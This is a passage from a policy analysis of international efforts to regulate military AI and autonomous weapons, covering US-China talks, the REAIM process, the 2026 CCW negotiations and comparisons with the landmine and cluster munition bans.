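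Shared definitions are a more modest aim, and unofficial talks have made some progress on them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. A speaker at one event said the participants found early on that they had no common definitions of key terms (Brookings, 2025). The participants published a glossary in August 2024. The plan was for each country's experts to write a parallel list, so that each side could see exactly what the other meant (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*).

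The Shenzhen understanding shows why this step is needed. An American official might take "human involvement" to mean that an officer approves each target, while a Chinese official might take it to mean that an officer switches the system on. Both could then sign the same sentence and continue with incompatible policies.

Other proposals deal with accidents. CNAS (2021) reported that scholars in both countries feared AI could speed up combat beyond human control. Some Chinese writers called this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans called it "hyperwar". The think tank's suggested remedies included an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It could set out how a captain should respond when an uncrewed boat comes too close. Neither navy would have to reveal its software or give up a weapon, so this is one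 of the easier proposals to accept.

Robin Geiss of UNIDIR went further at the Tsinghua event where Zhou spoke, suggesting a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. He said he wished the United States and China would take it up. A moratorium would be much harder to agree on than rules for accidents. If crossing a threshold gave one side a large military advantage, each would want to know that the other had stopped, and the proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or a way to check compliance.

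### Objections to relying on the two powers

The most immediate problem is the lack of a text. A Dutch officer can read the Pathways to find out what it recommends, but an American or Chinese officer has no comparable document from Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

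None of the bilateral commitments so far provides for verification either. That may be tolerable for nuclear launch decisions, where neither side has much to gain by cheating, but it is a serious weakness for faster weapons, especially since limits on software are hard for outsiders to check. CNAS's 2022 commentary, whose author had spoken with retired Chinese military leaders about the risks, concluded that neither side trusted the other on this issue.

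The agreements also depend heavily on two leaders, and the new institutions are fragile. China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade consultations, and in September Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt the AI talks too. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization argued in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that working-level talks and military crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized", and he could turn out to be right.

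Even a detailed and verified agreement would not apply to any other military, including those of Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and Israel, Turkey and Ukraine, which make their own military drones. Stokes's plan to bring in other nuclear powers would reduce this gap for nuclear weapons. Countries outside the agreement would still need norms for conventional weapons, and the REAIM governments have already done much of the work of writing them.

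### Can the bilateral talks and REAIM help each other?

Supporters of both tracks can reply that the two need not compete. Middle powers could supply wording and practical experience, and a US-Chinese agreement could make other governments more confident that restraint would not leave them vulnerable. Geiss seems to take this view, since his organization, UNIDIR, advises the REAIM hosts and he also wants Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium.

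Two months after the Seoul summit, Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower version of the Blueprint's nuclear clause, even though China had not endorsed the Blueprint. REAIM may have influenced the leaders, but the Blueprint's clause closely follows the 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, so it is at least as likely that American policy shaped both texts.

The rest of the wording is even weaker evidence. American officials were calling for "responsible" military AI before the first REAIM summit, and "prudent" and "always under human control" resemble wording in China's earlier statements.

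Naval diplomacy is a better example of one track helping the other. In April 2014 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, approved a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. That November the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe encounters that drew on the code. Dangerous incidents continued. In 2018, by the US Navy's account, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. But the multilateral code had at least given the two governments wording for a bilateral document.

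Both navies had already approved that code. The closest equivalent for AI is the Call to Action, the only REAIM document that both governments endorsed. Its language on human responsibility is vague, but it would give the Shenzhen understanding a written starting point. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

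## The case for a binding treaty without the great powers

Treaty advocates want to make law without waiting for the United States and China. Their treaty would cover only autonomous weapons, not the rest of military AI. They make their case most directly in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The coalition counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and rules that guarantee meaningful human control over the others. If some states refuse to take part, it argues, "those that still value international law" should go ahead.

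### The dispute over voluntary norms

Advocates of a treaty mainly complain that voluntary norms are too weak. A treaty can impose legal obligations. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, for example, requires its parties to make violations a crime at home, destroy their stocks within four years and report every year. A party that wants to leave must give six months' notice and explain why, whereas a government can abandon the Pathways simply by no longer mentioning it.

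Advocates also fear that voluntary norms will replace law, and the United States has given them reason to. A few weeks after American diplomats presented their own voluntary principles at The Hague, a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding instrument.

UN votes show no sign that REAIM is drawing support away from the treaty campaign. The General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023. It backed others by 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 29 October 2026, a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" passed by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons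 treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The biggest change was in the US position, since the United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one. But voting for a resolution takes little effort, and governments could keep doing so while working less toward a treaty.

The founders of REAIM reply that the two tracks complement each other. REAIM covers systems the treaty would not, and a military that already tests and documents its AI should find a treaty easier to obey. The Dutch have worked on both. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that the Netherlands chaired the CCW's expert group and led the drafting of its text, which more than 70 states have accepted as a basis for negotiations.

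South Korea's position is harder to reconcile with the campaigners'. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that talks should stay in the CCW and include all major states, because competing efforts would weaken the norms (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript). South Korea has joined neither the landmine ban nor the later ban on cluster munitions. REAIM and the treaty talks fit together easily while the talks stay in the CCW, where any state has a veto. If treaty supporters move to another forum, South Korea, one of REAIM's two founders, may not join them.

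### How the CCW talks ended in November 2026

The CCW regulates weapons through protocols, separate agreements that each state can choose to join. Treaty supporters wanted a new protocol on autonomous weapons. They could draw on a set of "elements" for a future instrument, which the expert group had agreed to by consensus on 4 September.

The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. Militaries should limit such a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, and be able to switch it off where feasible. But the group did not agree on which weapons to ban. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

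The Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what the group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a year of treaty negotiations (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee suggested two years. The table compares these plans with the American one and the result, drawing on a Japanese news report on the conference documents (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

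| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

Midway through the week, the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so broad support was not enough, and the conference could not even adopt its agenda.

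*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Løvold writes for an advocacy group, Lex International, and relies partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. The majority first dropped the word "protocol", hoping to win Russian and US support. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both phrases had been removed, and the states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected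 to "negotiate" but did not name them.

Russia's objection was consistent with what it had said in September. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion, and thought each state should choose its own form of human control.

The United States set out a more detailed position in a working paper that Edwards (2026) summarises in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that such rules would avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified. It also said nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. The point about speed is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the United States had not stopped supporting the voluntary norms it already had.

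China abstained on the October resolution, and in September it supported developing rules within the CCW as long as everyone could accept the next mandate. Its own idea of a ban is very narrow. In a 2022 working paper, China described "unacceptable" weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they evolve on their own. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban without giving up much.

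Under the new mandate, the expert group must recommend in 2028 whether its text should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, but the United States did not get the five years and explicitly non-binding text it had asked for. Either country can still block a recommendation for binding law, because the group will work by consensus.

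Treaty supporters have another option within the CCW, because Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. That is only one more than the threshold, and some of the 66 might not want a conference that the great powers opposed. Under the same article, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would surely cite that phrase to demand a veto at the new conference too. A treaty outside the CCW would avoid this problem, and states have taken that route twice before.

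### Whom a treaty would bind

A treaty binds the states that join it. If Austria and 100 other countries banned autonomous weapons that target people, the United States could keep building them without breaking the treaty.

A treaty rule may also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary international law, which happens when countries generally follow the rule and do so because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test for this in its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed using a rule from a convention that West Germany had not ratified, and argued that the rule had become custom. The court rejected their argument, holding that state practice had to be "extensive and virtually uniform" and to include the states "whose interests are specially affected".

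The United States, China and Russia would have a strong claim to be specially affected by a rule on autonomous weapons, because they develop these weapons and expect to fight with them. Some lawyers reply that the countries where the weapons are used have an equally strong claim. Ukraine, for example, would then also count as specially affected, but state practice would still not be "virtually uniform" while the largest militaries did something else.

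Even if a customary rule did form, a state could exempt itself by objecting openly and consistently from the start. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. The American working paper and the votes against the resolution would help the United States and Russia build a record of objection. China's record is more ambiguous because it abstains but also calls for human control.

A treaty has few legal ways to bind states that haven't joined it. Most advocates rely more on stigma. They argue that a widely supported ban makes a weapon embarrassing to use, sell or finance, even for governments that never accepted the ban.

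### What the landmine and cluster munition bans achieved

Both bans followed disappointments in the CCW. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban themselves, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Ten years later Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, and 107 states adopted that treaty in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither treaty.

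The figures below come mainly from the *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*, annual surveys by the groups that campaigned for the bans.

| | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 161 in early 2026 | Just over 110 in 2025 |
| Stocks destroyed by parties | More than 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, with about 179 million bomblets |
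| States still producing, or keeping the option | About a dozen; around 40 have stopped | 17; another 18 have stopped |

Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared after the mid-1990s. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose to more than 6,200 in 2024. These totals include casualties from home-made mines laid by armed groups and from bomblets that failed to explode, so they are a rough measure of either treaty's effect. Clearance and the end of some wars also explain part of the initial decline.

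Countries that did not join the weapons bans also changed their behavior. The United States has not used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and has paid for more mine clearance than any other country. China says it has cut its stockpile, once estimated at 110 million mines, to fewer than five million. After Norway and Britain signed the cluster munition ban, the United States removed the cluster munitions it had stored in both countries. In 2016 the American manufacturer Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions, citing the political environment.

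In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that a treaty of this kind can change what counts as acceptable conduct even for states that reject it. In his account, these states explain their behaviour by the treaty's standards and often move part of the way towards them. The American record on mines between 1997 and 2022 fits this argument well. It is weaker evidence that the mine ban treaty caused the change in American policy, because Congress banned mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty.

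### What happened when the weapons became useful again

Russia has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. Of the 1,172 cluster munition casualties recorded worldwide in 2022, 916 were in Ukraine. Ukraine has used cluster munitions as well, and the United States began supplying it with more in July 2023. In November 2024, the United States approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine was a party to the treaty that bans them.

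Then parties began to leave. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munition ban. Later that year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an end to the Biden-era policy that had limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula.

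All five departing states border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason for leaving. This is the prisoner's dilemma that worries the Dutch defence minister. A state can honour a ban for years while its neighbour keeps the weapon, then decide that doing so has become too dangerous. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, as did the great majority of the other parties, few of which face a similar threat.

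The bans therefore seem to have influenced non-parties most when they had little need for the weapons. In 1996 a group of retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, publicly called a mine ban militarily responsible. A comparable group seems unlikely to say the same about a ban on autonomous drones today.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

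Software is much harder to check than mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse and watch soldiers blow up. A drone that asks its operator to confirm each target looks identical to one with that step switched off, and an update could change a whole fleet overnight. Inspectors would need to read the code and then make sure that nobody altered it after they left, and few armed forces would let foreigners do either. After a strike, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target. The drone's logs might show this, but the military that launched it usually controls them.

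Software also has many uses. A programme that recognises vehicles can guide an attack or warn a crew that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance. A treaty would have to restrict how militaries use such a programme, since it would make little sense for them to destroy it.

Finally, autonomous weapons probably offer a larger military advantage than mines did, especially where jamming stops remotely piloted drones. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison in this respect. It has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a weapon because of it.

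Advocates can answer the verification objection by pointing out that the mine ban has no permanent inspectorate either. Its parties have never used its procedure for sending official fact-finding missions. They rely on national reports and on outside researchers, who find mines in the ground and publish the evidence. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work similarly if it regulated visible choices, such as whether a manufacturer advertises a weapon that hunts people or whether an army trains its operators to approve each attack. This approach would be much more reliable at catching open violations than at catching a hidden software setting.

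Supporters of a binding treaty can also point to the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons, which shows that states can ban a weapon before any army has used it in war. But the United States, China and Russia all joined that protocol, and none of them had much to lose by giving up the weapon.

The advocates' best argument is that a treaty could limit the spread of autonomous weapons even if the United States and China did not sign it. Most states will never design advanced autonomous weapons themselves and would have to buy them. If 100 of these states refused to buy weapons that target people without human approval, manufacturers would lose part of their export market, and fewer armies would have such weapons when a war began. The United States and China could still buy the weapons for their own forces.
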